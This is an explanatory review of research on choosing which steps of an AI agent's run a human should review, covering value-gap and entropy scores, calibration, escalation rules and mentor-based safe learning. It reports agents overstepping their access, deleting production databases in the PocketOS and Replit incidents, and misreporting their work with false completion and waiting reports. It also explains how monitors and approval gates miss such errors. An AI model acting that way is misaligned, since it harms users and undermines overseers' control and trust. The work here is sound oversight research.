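# Directing limited human oversight to the critical moments in agent episodes

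## Agent episodes, reviewers and the problem of choosing what to review

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or steering a machine. It takes in the result of each action and acts again until it finishes or gives up. Human oversight of an agent means that a person can check what it does and can stop or correct it. One attempt at a task may contain hundreds or thousands of actions, and a person can examine only a few of them carefully. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to score each decision by how much it matters (an importance score) or by how unsure the agent is (an uncertainty score), so that the decisions with the highest scores go to a person. However, a person's attention may not help at a high-scoring decision, and much of the research is about this problem.

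### A run of 200 steps

Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent to repair a failing test in a trial copy of a company's software. The agent makes 200 tool calls (requests to read a file, run a command or contact another service). Nearly all are harmless. The agent opens files, searches for a function name, edits a few lines and runs the tests again. But call 143 deletes a storage volume of customer records, which the agent mistook for leftover test data. Each call with its immediate result is a step. The whole sequence, from the instruction to the final message, is an episode, or run.

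The run is invented, but call 143 is based on a real incident. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes the incident, which happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a maker of software for car rental firms. An agent in the coding tool Cursor hit a credential problem in a test environment, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the live database and its backups with a single call that took nine seconds. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the outage at 30 hours. The hosting company later said that it had restored the data.

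Without review, the engineer learns about call 143 from customers. Written instructions are a weak substitute for review. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent made by Replit wiped a live database during a code freeze, a standing order to change nothing. The report was based on posts by the entrepreneur who was testing the agent.

Reviewing everything takes too long. At one minute a step, the 200 steps take more than three hours to read, which may be longer than the engineer would have needed to repair the test. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. It suggests that this is partly because approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. People who do approve every step tend to stop reading closely, which *AI Agents Push Humans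 Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) discusses as "approval fatigue".

The engineer could also choose steps at random. With time to review only ten of the 200 steps, or 5%, the engineer would have a one in twenty chance of including call 143, and would have to review a hundred for an even chance. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for 720 answers to factual questions, half of them wrong. Reviewing a random 20% of the answers left 80% of the wrong ones unseen. Random sampling is therefore a poor way to stop a single deletion, though it is a good way to estimate how often an agent errs over many runs.

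Selecting what to review looks promising because consequences are spread unevenly across an agent's actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recorded run in which an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The log covers 22 minutes and has 201 events, 98 of them agent actions. Only two of those actions, the renaming and the misdirected message, changed anything outside the agent. A reviewer who saw just those two would have understood the failure.

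### Where the idea and its vocabulary come from

Much of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Reward is a number that measures success, such as a point in a game or a 1 when all the software's tests pass. A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. In an agent built on a language model, the policy is the model together with the software around it. The action value, or Q-value, is the total reward expected if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. Opening one file before another has almost the same action value as opening them in the reverse order, but deleting the customers' records has a far lower one.

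The idea of a budget also comes from reinforcement learning. In research on advice, a teacher may advise a learning agent only a fixed number of times, so it must save the advice for the situations where it matters most. Mitchell and colleagues draw on a warning from the study of automation. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less practised and informed its human operator is when they have to step in.

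Software agents have made this an everyday problem. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) found that in about 400,000 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, the agent took around ten actions for each user instruction, and sometimes more than a hundred. Anthropic also reports that stretches of uninterrupted work at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, and mentions systems of several agents that run for hours. These figures stop in the spring of 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports fast progress since then, so current runs are probably longer.

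### Four questions about a step

A step is worth a reviewer's time only if several separate conditions hold, and a single score rarely measures more than one of them.

One question is whether the agent's choice at a given moment matters. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the video game Pong. While the ball is far away, the paddle can move up or down and still have time to return, but when the ball is close, a wrong move loses the point. They define true criticality as the expected loss of reward if random actions replace the agent's own for a set number of steps. In another game, Beamrider, the 5% of moments that their method rated least tolerant of error contained 47% of one agent's losses. They conclude that supervising those moments could "potentially" prevent about half of the losses, but nobody intervened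 to test this.

Whether a moment is critical is separate from whether the agent is likely to be wrong. A skilled agent handles many critical moments properly. It may also hesitate between two file names that would work equally well, then delete the wrong volume without any sign of doubt.

Even an answer that is certainly wrong may not be worth a reviewer's time, because a correction may not help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that two runs with the same risk of failure can differ greatly in how easily the agent recovers. Opening the wrong file, for instance, may be easy to reverse. Park and colleagues measured the effect of taking this into account by ranking their 720 answers in two ways, first by the risk of being wrong, and then by that risk multiplied by the severity of the error and the ease of repairing it. With a review budget of 20%, both rankings selected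 nearly the same number of wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to repair about 43 of those selected by the first ranking and about 102 of those selected by the second. The errors were artificial, and fixed rules decided what counted as repairable, so the size of the gap may not carry over to human reviewers.

A correction can also make an agent perform worse. In *From Uncertainty to Action*, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested two agents on a benchmark of tasks in simulated phone apps. They inserted automatic advice at a random step of runs that would have succeeded without it. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score fell by as much as 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, depending on the kind of advice.

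Finally, the person has to catch the error in time. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that in September 2026 a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to notice and react. Having enough time does not guarantee that the person will catch the error, either. Simon Willison describes on his weblog a vendor's test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one plainly dangerous command among routine permission requests, and only 13.6% refused it.

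Four steps from the invented run show how the answers come apart.

| Step | Does the choice matter? | Is the agent likely to be wrong? | Would a correction help? | Would the person catch the error in time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31: picks one of two equally good names for a function | No | No, though it is unsure | No | There is no error |
| 88: applies a well-tested change to the layout of a database | Yes | No | No, and it could do harm | There is no error |
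| 143: deletes the storage volume | Yes | Yes, though it may seem sure | Yes, before the call runs | Only if the call waits and the reviewer knows what the volume holds |
| 200: reports that the work is complete and nothing is lost | Hardly, since the data are gone | Yes | It corrects the report only | Probably, but too late for the data |

Ranking steps by uncertainty would probably select step 31, while ranking them by importance selects steps 88 and 143. Only step 143 is worth reviewing, and only before the call runs.

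### Before, during and after

A person can come in at three points, and each asks something different of a score.

When review happens before an action, the agent proposes a call and waits for a decision. Claude Code does this for every action unless the user changes the settings. A score used to choose which calls to review must be ready within seconds and can use only the steps so far and the proposed call. The review budget also has to be allocated without knowledge of later steps. If the tenth and last review goes to step 120, none remains for step 143.

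The simplest gate holds only irreversible actions for review. Of nearly a million tool calls that Anthropic sampled, 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, a run of 200 calls would contain one or two, which fits almost any review budget. However, the estimate comes from a language model that judged each call in isolation, and the rate must vary a good deal between kinds of work. A bigger problem is that someone has to know what a call will affect before labelling it irreversible. At PocketOS, the agent was trying to fix a problem in the test environment when it deleted storage that belonged to the live system.

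In a takeover, a person assumes control during the run. The term comes from automated driving, and with software agents a takeover is usually an interruption. The score has to be updated throughout the run and used to warn the person early enough for them to work out what is going on. Practice seems to be moving toward this kind of oversight. New users of Claude Code let it act without approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and very experienced users do so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving to monitoring, though the counts do not show whether the interruptions came at the right moments. Interruption suits slow failures, such as the 81 turns of waiting, but is too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds.

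The agent can also start the exchange by escalating, which means handing a decision to a person or a stronger system. Escalation uses up attention just as an alarm does. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) gives agents a fixed interruption budget and adds a check that approves, replaces or blocks each question before it reaches the user. The check doesn't cover tool actions, so an agent that deletes something without asking would never trigger it.

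An audit takes place after the run, when speed no longer matters and the whole record is available. Grushin and colleagues estimate true criticality by replaying an episode many times with random actions inserted, which is usually too slow for live use but acceptable for finding out why an agent lost. For commercial agents, *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) has a language model read the record and list candidate failure steps for developers to inspect. An audit score has to rank the steps within a run, and it should point to where the trouble began rather than where it became visible. Wang and colleagues used a language model to annotate 88 failed runs from one public collection. The model placed the origin a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible a median of two-thirds of the run's length later. In 59% of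 the runs, the model's origin was within one step of the decisive mistake that humans had labelled.

An audit comes too late to save the customers' records, but it can still help when the work has had no outside effect, because the agent can start again before anyone relies on the result. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compared restarting when a run finished with low confidence to pausing mid-run whenever confidence dropped. Restarting was more accurate for a similar number of steps, with both models and on all three benchmarks.

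### How many flags are real

Researchers usually evaluate a score by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Li and colleagues report an AUROC of up to 0.73 for spotting failed runs, which means their classifier ranks a random failed run as riskier than a random successful one up to 73% of the time. AUROC doesn't account for how rare the bad cases are, which matters a great deal to a reviewer.

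Suppose that one of the 200 steps is faulty, and that a detector flags 90% of faulty steps and 5% of sound ones. Even if it can only flag or not flag, its AUROC is about 0.93. In an average run it raises 0.9 true flags and 199 × 0.05, or about 10, false ones. The share of flags that are real is then

0.9 / (0.9 + 9.95) ≈ 0.083,

or one in twelve. If only one run in ten contains a fault at all, the other nine runs add 90 false flags, and the share drops to less than one in a hundred. For half of the flags to be real in the original case, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45%.

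The detector is still useful. It cuts the reading from 200 steps to about eleven, and those steps include the fault nine times out of ten, compared with about one time in eighteen for eleven steps chosen at random. But the reviewer has to find the real flag among the false ones, so calibration matters. Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the agent, or the detector, is right. A calibrated detector would attach a probability of about 8% to its flags. A detector that showed 90% would mislead the reviewer even if it ranked the steps equally well.

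*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* stresses that calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration over the whole run. Suppose an agent reports 99% confidence at every step and is right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent, only 13% of its 200-step runs will be free of errors. If the errors all fall in the same few runs, that figure could be as high as 99%, even though the step scores are the same.

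A correct flag also doesn't prevent a deletion unless the reviewer refuses the call. If reviewers refused the flagged call as rarely as the testers in Willison's account refused the dangerous command, a detector that flags 90% of faults would prevent the deletion in about 12% of runs. A flag might make reviewers more careful than those testers were, but it might not after eleven false alarms.

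## What the scores measure and what a review is worth

Counting false alarms requires first deciding what a score should detect. Importance and uncertainty scores are often computed from the same numbers, the agent's action values and action probabilities, but a step that ranks near the top for importance can rank near the bottom for uncertainty. Neither ranking necessarily matches how much a review of each step would help.

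### Scores for how much a choice matters

The oldest of the formulas is a subtraction. Torrey and Taylor (2013), in *Teaching on a Budget*, use it to spend a limited budget of advice. Their teacher, a program already trained on the task, scores each situation s that a beginner meets by

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the action value of action a, and the maximum and minimum run over the available actions. This is the value gap between the best option and the worst. If all actions lead to the same reward, the gap is zero and advice would be wasted. The teacher gives advice when the gap reaches a threshold, for as long as the budget lasts.

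Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, compared the best action with the average one instead. They wanted to show a robot's prospective users the few situations in which its choice really matters, so that the users could decide how far to trust it. Their condition for a critical situation is

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t,

which holds when acting at random would turn out much worse than acting well.

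A third formula uses the variance of the action values. Spielberg and Azaria (2019), in *The Concept of Criticality in Reinforcement Learning*, described the criticality of a situation as proportional to the variance of the optimal action values across actions. In *Criticality-Based Varying Step-Number Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), they loosened this to any measure, scaled from 0 to 1, of how much the expected reward varies with the action, because they wanted people to supply the score and people seldom know the optimal policy. Karino, Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2020), in *Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return*, asked how much the variance in an agent's eventual reward falls, on average, once the agent has chosen its next action. The total variance is the variance between actions plus the average variance that remains after each action, so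 the reduction equals the variance of Q(s, a) over the actions, which they weight equally. They treat the top 10% of situations as critical.

With only two actions, all three formulas rank steps in the same order. If the gap between the actions' values is g, the best action exceeds the average by g/2, and the variance is g²/4. With more actions, the rankings can differ. Suppose an agent has ten actions, each worth either 10 or 0.

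| Options worth 10 | Options worth 0 | Best minus worst | Best minus average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 9 | 9 |

Best minus worst gives the same score to a step with one fatal option among ten as to a step with one safe option among ten. This is a serious weakness for an agent with a command line, because it could wipe the disk at any step, so every step has an enormous gap. Best minus average accounts for how common the bad options are, but deleting a storage volume is one bad call among thousands of possible harmless ones, so it would barely move the average.

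Spielberg and Azaria describe a similar difficulty with a car on a straight, empty road. Almost anything the driver does is harmless, so the variance is low, yet a sudden turn of the wheel would put the car into a wall. They suggest weighting each action by the probability that the agent will take it. The road is then critical for a driver who often swerves but not for one who never does. This is sensible, but the weighted score depends on the agent's habits as well as the consequences of the actions, so it changes as the agent learns.

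All these formulas score one action at a time and assume that the agent follows its usual policy afterwards. A mistake that the agent would repair at the next step therefore rightly produces a small gap. True criticality, which replaces several actions in a row, can give a different result. A threshold on single steps can also miss a long stretch of moderately important steps. Spielberg and Azaria note this about their own score, and their learning algorithm adds up criticality over successive situations until the total reaches 1.

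### The conflict of sign

The usual uncertainty score is entropy, which measures how widely an agent's probabilities are spread over its options:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

Entropy is zero when the agent is certain to take one action, and one bit when the agent is equally likely to take either of two. High entropy is a natural reason to ask for help.

Huang and colleagues use entropy in the opposite way, defining a situation as critical under their policy-based measure when the policy's entropy is low. This definition depends on training the robot with maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which gives the policy a bonus for acting randomly, so that it becomes random except where the choice of action matters. Without the bonus, a policy may become almost deterministic, which makes every situation look critical. Even with the bonus, Huang and colleagues found action values more reliable than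 entropy. A policy can gain the bonus through quirks of the environment, for instance by varying among extreme actions that the simulator clips to the same limit.

The value gap has also been used in two opposite ways. According to Torrey and Taylor, *On integrating apprentice learning and reinforcement learning* (Clouse, 1996) introduced it to approximate a learner's confidence. When the gap is computed from a learner's half-trained values, a small gap means that the learner cannot tell its options apart, which is a reason to help. Torrey and Taylor compute the gap from the teacher's fully trained values, and they treat a large gap as the reason to help.

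| Quantity | Review for importance when it is | Review for uncertainty when it is |
|---|---|---|
| Value gap | Large | Small |
| Entropy of the agent's actions | Low | High |

An agent's action probabilities can have high entropy because the agent doesn't know which action is best or because several actions are about equally good, and entropy alone cannot distinguish these cases. *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* refers to recordings in which several well-trained policies agree at critical points and diverge at less important ones. Disagreement among good policies therefore suggests that the choice matters less. *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* describes a learner that copies two teachers who prefer different actions in the same situation. The learner splits its probability between the two actions and so appears highly uncertain. If both actions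 are acceptable, a method that queries the teachers whenever the learner is uncertain will produce redundant questions.

### What a review is worth

Neither importance nor uncertainty is what a reviewer wants to know. The value of a review follows from comparing the expected loss with and without it. Let p be the chance that the agent's action is wrong, ℓ the reward lost if the wrong action stands, and c the chance that the reviewer corrects it. Without a review, the expected loss is p × ℓ. With a review, the error survives with probability 1 − c, so the expected loss is p × (1 − c) × ℓ. If the review costs k, its value is the difference less that cost:

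value of review = p × ℓ × c − k.

The agent should escalate when this number is positive. With a perfect reviewer, c is 1, and the agent should escalate when the expected harm from the error outweighs the burden of the review.

The loss ℓ covers whether the choice matters, and p covers whether the agent is likely to be wrong. The factor c covers the two remaining conditions, that the reviewer catches the error and has a remedy that works. Because the formula multiplies these factors, a step is not worth reviewing if any of them is zero, however high the others are. The cost k includes the reviewer's time and the delay to the agent. Under a fixed review budget, it also includes what the reviewer could have gained by saving the review for a later step. The formula assumes that a review never damages a sound action. If it can, the expected damage must also be subtracted, and the disruption rates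 from rerun episodes are one way to estimate it.

Torrey and Taylor test an all-or-nothing version of this product, which they call mistake correcting. The student announces its intended action, and the teacher intervenes only if the gap reaches the threshold and the action differs from the teacher's choice. They treat this as an upper bound on what a teacher can achieve, because students in their setting normally don't announce their actions in advance. A coding agent that waits for permission does announce every call, but the teacher in their method also knows the right action, and a score that selects steps for human review has to work without that knowledge.

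### Five steps with two options each

Five invented steps show how far the scores can differ from the value of review. At each step, the agent chooses between two options. The table lists the true action values with the better option first, the agent's estimates in the same order, and the chance that the agent takes the better option. The last column assumes a perfect reviewer and ignores the cost of reviewing.

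| Step | True values | Agent's estimates | Chance of better option | Agent's own gap | Entropy (bits) | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 and 9.8 | 10 and 9.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| B | 10 and 0 | 10 and 0 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| C | 10 and 0 | 6 and 4 | 0.6 | 2 | 0.97 | 4 |
| D | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| E | 10 and 0 | 9 and 10 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.14 | 9.8 |

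The gain from a review is the chance of error times the loss from that error. At step A the agent errs half the time but loses only 0.2, so the gain is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. At step B an error would lose 10, but the agent errs only 1% of the time, so the gain is again 0.1. At step C an error would also lose 10, and the agent errs 40% of the time, so the gain is 4. At step D an error would lose nothing, so the gain is 0. At step E the agent's estimates rank the options in the wrong order, so it almost always takes the worse one, and the gain is 0.98 × 10 = 9.8.

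If the reviewer has time for two steps, reviewing C and E gains the most, 13.8 in total. The agent's own gap ranks B first and C second, and reviewing those two gains 4.1. Choosing by high entropy leads to A and D, which gain 0.1. Two steps picked at random would gain 5.6 on average, more than either score achieves. The numbers are invented to show these failures and don't indicate how often such steps occur in practice.

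Selecting low-entropy steps, as Huang and colleagues do, works better here. It picks B and E, for a gain of 9.9. But it picks E only because E looks like B, a step the agent handles well. In a run of 200 calls with dozens of steps like B, this method would spread the budget among them, and E would be one of many candidates.

Steps B, C and E differ in their chance of error, but the gap would not show this even if the true values were known, because the true gap is 10 at all three.

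The number of steps to review depends on how much gain is needed to justify a review. If each review must gain more than 0.5, only C and E are worth reviewing. If the threshold is 0.05, A and B also become worthwhile, though barely. An imperfect reviewer can also change the ranking of steps. Suppose the reviewer always corrects the agent at C, where it visibly hesitates, but accepts its confident explanation at E two times out of three. The gain at E then falls to about 3.3, below the gain of 4 at C.

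### The confident mistake

Step E resembles call 143, the deletion of the storage volume. The agent is wrong and the consequences are severe, but none of its own numbers indicate this. Its entropy is low, and its gap is only 1 because it overrates the bad option by 10 and slightly underrates the good one.

Even the right formula fails when its inputs come from the agent. The agent estimates that it takes the better option at E 98% of the time and would lose 1 by taking the other. It therefore values a review of E at 0.02 × 1 = 0.02, when the true value is 9.8. The same calculation gives 0.8 for C and 0.1 each for A and B. An agent that applied the formula perfectly to these estimates would ask about C first, which is an improvement, but would leave E until almost last.

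Weighting the variance by the agent's action probabilities doesn't solve the problem. If two options' true values differ by g and the agent picks one of them with probability p, this variance is p(1 − p)g², which is the same for an agent that errs 2% of the time as for one that errs 98% of the time. Computed from the true values, the variance is 24 for C and about 2 for E.

Huang and colleagues call this a false-negative critical state, in which the choice matters but the policy does not treat it as critical. Their remedy is to show the user, before deployment, the situations that the policy does treat as critical, so that the user can notice which ones are missing. If a self-driving car's critical situations include red lights and people on crossings, but not people crossing elsewhere, the passenger knows when to be ready to take the wheel. The user has to remember the list and notice what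 is missing, which is much easier for driving than for an agent with thousands of possible commands.

Otherwise, the warning has to come from a source whose errors differ from the agent's. A fixed rule could hold every irreversible call for review. It would stop the agent at E without an estimate of p, but it would also stop the agent at B if that step were irreversible, and a review there would gain very little. Alternatively, a second model could estimate the action values. If its estimates were exact, it could choose the action itself, so in practice it will use fewer resources and be less accurate than the review it is supposed to direct.

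### The doomed state

Step D has a gap of zero because both options are worth nothing. An importance score therefore gives it the lowest possible rank, even if nothing can help because the agent has already caused a disaster. Du and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts*, raise this objection against the best-minus-average score. When a collision is imminent, braking, steering and accelerating may all have about the same value, so the score does not mark the situation as critical. They also describe the reverse case, in which a car follows another at a safe distance with cars on both sides. Its only good option is to keep its speed, so the gap is large although nothing dangerous is happening.

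Du and Driggs-Campbell tested the objection on a simulated three-lane highway, where they searched for traffic that would make a driving agent crash. They first directed the search toward situations with a large gap between the best and average action values. This only slightly raised the share of steps that violated formal driving-safety rules, compared with a search based on the distance to the car ahead. They then trained a classifier on people's judgments of which situations were dangerous. In one of two starting configurations, using the classifier raised the median share of violating steps from 21% to 32%.

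This is good evidence that a value gap is a poor measure of danger, but it doesn't show that reviewers should look where danger is greatest. People label the last instant before a crash as dangerous, which is the right label for someone searching for crashes, but a person who takes over at that instant cannot prevent it. The gap there is correctly zero if the purpose is to choose between actions. It is also zero when success is already certain. In the game Breakout, Karino and colleagues show a frame that their score does not mark as critical because the paddle will return the ball whatever the agent does next. A score based on the gap alone would be the same for this frame as for a lost game.

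The agent needed help earlier, at the step that led to the doomed state D. Suppose that step offered one path worth 10 and another that led to D. The gap there was 10, and a review could have saved all of it. An accurate importance score would have marked that step. But if the agent's estimates reflect the danger only once it reaches D, they show no gap at the earlier step, and the choice there becomes another confident mistake.

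The total reward the agent can still expect, however, drops from 10 to 0 when it enters D. A monitor that tracks this expectation can raise an alarm there, even though every option at D is equally bad. Since changing the next action would achieve nothing, the right response is to stop the run, limit the damage or restart from a saved copy.

### When an agent should stop and ask

Optimal stopping is the mathematics of when to stop collecting evidence and act. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies it to a small language model that writes an answer in T steps and may hand the task to a larger model at any point. The small model's belief b at step t is the probability that its finished answer would be right, given the signals so far, such as the entropies of the tokens it has produced. The larger model is right with probability q. The penalties are L for a wrong answer, γ for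 handing over, and κ for each further step by the small model.

Handing over now has an expected cost of γ + (1 − q)L. Finishing alone has an expected cost of (T − t)κ + (1 − b)L. Handing over is cheaper when

b < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

At the last step the final term is zero. If the larger model is right 90% of the time (q = 0.9), a wrong answer has a loss of 1 (L = 1) and handing over has a penalty of 0.15 (γ = 0.15), the small model should hand over whenever its belief b that its own answer is right is below 0.75. This is the value-of-review rule in another form, since (q − b)L is the expected reduction in loss and γ is the penalty for handing over. The reduction depends on q − b because the larger model replaces the whole answer, even if it was already right.

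The rule compares handing over now with never handing over. The small model could also wait for another signal, which is valuable because it could then decide with better evidence. Shaikh proves that the best policy still has one threshold on b for each step, provided that the signals are independent given the outcome. The thresholds may rise or fall during a run, and Shaikh withdraws an earlier claim that they always rise.

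The difference can be large. In a simulation with 40 low-cost steps, the optimal thresholds stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, then jumped to 0.75. The now-or-never rule started with a threshold of 0.828, above the small model's average success rate of 0.60, and handed over 62% of the queries at the first step. It reached 93.4% accuracy, while the optimal policy handed over 40% of the queries and reached 96.0% at a lower cost.

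Waiting helps in this simulation because a mistake does no harm until the model delivers its answer. But when an agent is about to delete a storage volume, evidence that arrives after the call comes too late. Shaikh's model contains no irreversible step before the end, so its very low early thresholds do not carry over to agents that act on live systems, where each irreversible call counts as a final step.

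All of this assumes the belief is right, but a real model has only an estimate of it. Shaikh shows that under the now-or-never threshold, relying on the estimate adds a loss of at most L times the average distance between the estimate and the true belief. If a wrong answer carries a loss of 100 and the estimate is off by 0.1 on average, the added loss is at most 10 per decision. With other thresholds, the bound needs an additional term. Shaikh concludes that better calibration matters more than a cleverer rule.

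A model that outputs a belief of 60% on every query, and is right on 60% of them, is perfectly calibrated, but its belief doesn't help in choosing which queries to hand over. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the belief and the outcome, which also penalizes failing to use useful evidence.

The bound compares the agent with the best policy that uses the same signals. If some confident mistakes produce the same signals as correct answers, the best policy misses them too, and an agent can match it perfectly while the disasters continue. Shaikh simulated this by giving some failing queries the signals of successful ones. As these queries rose from zero to 30% of the failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The share of queries handed over also fell, from 47% to 37%, although more queries needed help.

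Shaikh also tried a simple version on 257 short programming tasks, with a model of 1.5 billion parameters handing over to one of 7 billion. The smaller model solved 62.3% of the tasks alone and the larger one 80.9%. With a constant threshold of 0.5, the smaller model handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and the pair solved 74.7%. The pair generated slightly fewer tokens than the smaller model did alone, because they abandoned failing answers early. But that count weights tokens from both models equally, even though the larger model uses more computation per token. The test also did not use the optimal thresholds, so it supports the general approach more than the theorem.

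Two of the theorem's assumptions do not hold. First, token signals are correlated, so a model that treats them as independent counts the same evidence several times and becomes overconfident. Second, the helper's reliability, q, is not constant. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed. Tasks that are hard for the agent tend to be hard for the helper too, so a rule with a fixed q will overestimate the helper's reliability on the tasks where the agent asks for help most.

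### Learning safely from a mentor

Shaikh's model needs past runs with known outcomes to learn its beliefs. An agent in new surroundings has no such record, and it cannot always build one by trial and error, because some errors are permanent. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies what such an agent can achieve if it can ask a mentor. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks the mentor, who then shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the product of these probabilities is the agent's chance of surviving the whole sequence. Regret is how far that chance falls short of the mentor's. The goal is for both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as the sequence gets longer.

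Their first theorem shows that, in the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor for help at a rate that shrinks to zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and makes one of two actions slightly risky in each. What the mentor shows the agent in one section doesn't help it in the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it hasn't asked.

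Small risks then accumulate. Suppose an agent takes 100,000 steps across 1,000 sections, asks 100 questions, and runs an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 4,000 with each wrong action. It asks about at most a tenth of the sections and guesses wrong in half of the rest. Over the whole sequence, the expected number of catastrophes is about 11, and the agent's chance of survival is below 1 in 50,000. Because every gap is tiny, no single step would have attracted a reviewer's attention.

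Both the negative theorem and the positive one that follows it assume local generalization: the mentor's action in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, with the extra risk at most a constant times the distance between the two. The positive theorem also assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary sense. The agent keeps a weighted set of candidate policies and follows their advice in familiar situations. It asks the mentor when the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor showed it the action it now intends to take. Learning keeps the number of mistakes low, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the harm from each mistake. Under these conditions, the regret and the share of situations in which the agent asks both approach zero.

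This rule for asking uses unfamiliarity rather than the value gap or entropy. Unfamiliarity can reveal a confident mistake that the agent's other numbers don't show, if the mistake occurs somewhere new. The algorithm also asks at random in familiar situations, because it has no other way to detect that the policy it relies on there is wrong. The guarantee therefore depends partly on random checks, even though they are an inefficient way to catch a single deletion.

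Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend the result to agents that must earn reward as well as survive, and whose actions determine which situations they meet next. They compare the agent's whole run with the run the mentor would have had from the same start. Some earlier theories compare only the actions in the situations the agent reaches. By that standard, an agent that has ruined everything counts as successful from then on, because all its remaining options are equally bad. Comparing whole runs avoids this doomed-state problem.

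The guarantee is weak because it allows many questions. Ignoring constants, the bound on questions over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million steps, this allows questions at about 3% of steps with one dimension, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. With ten dimensions, getting down to 5% would take about 4 × 10²⁸ steps. These are worst-case bounds, and Plaut and colleagues expect that an initial set of recorded data would improve them considerably. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

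They also list assumptions that real systems do not meet. The agent must observe its situation completely and measure perfectly how far it is from earlier ones, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs. The assumption of local generalization is just as demanding. Two storage volumes may have almost identical names, sizes and creation dates when one holds leftover test data and the other holds customer records. An agent that has deleted a dozen test volumes with the mentor's approval would find the customers' volume familiar. For the theorem to apply, the distance measure would have to place the two far apart, which requires knowing in advance which differences matter.

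The mentor has to be good as well. Regret compares the agent with the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor can satisfy the theorem and still cause a catastrophe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell write that it may be better not to deploy the agent at all without a mentor who is almost always safe. The mentor must also answer every question before the agent acts, no matter how many the agent has already asked.

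In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act instead. The agent's average regret still approaches zero if the situations come independently from one fixed distribution. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, the agent cannot safely learn which actions are beneficial, and no algorithm can make average regret approach zero.

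## Experiments with game-playing agents

The theorems about mentors allow an agent to ask far more questions than a person could answer. In games, researchers can set a small oversight budget and measure its effect, because games have exact scores and a computer can replay any moment repeatedly. A program usually replaces the human overseer, so these experiments test the choice of moments, not the reviewer.

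### A fixed budget of advice

Torrey and Taylor compared four rules for when their trained teacher gives a beginner advice from a limited budget. Under early advising, the teacher names the right action at every step until the budget runs out. Importance advising saves the budget for steps with a large value gap. Mistake correcting adds the condition that the student has announced a wrong action. Under predictive advising, the student doesn't announce its actions, so the teacher predicts them with a classifier trained after each game on the student's recent choices.

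Torrey and Taylor used two games. In Pac-Man, the player collects points in a maze while being chased by four ghosts. The student trained for 1,000 games, and the teacher could give advice 1,000 times in total, about half the number of steps in one well-played game. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley, and the teacher could give advice 100 times. They measured learning speed as the area under the curve of the student's score, averaged over at least 30 training runs.

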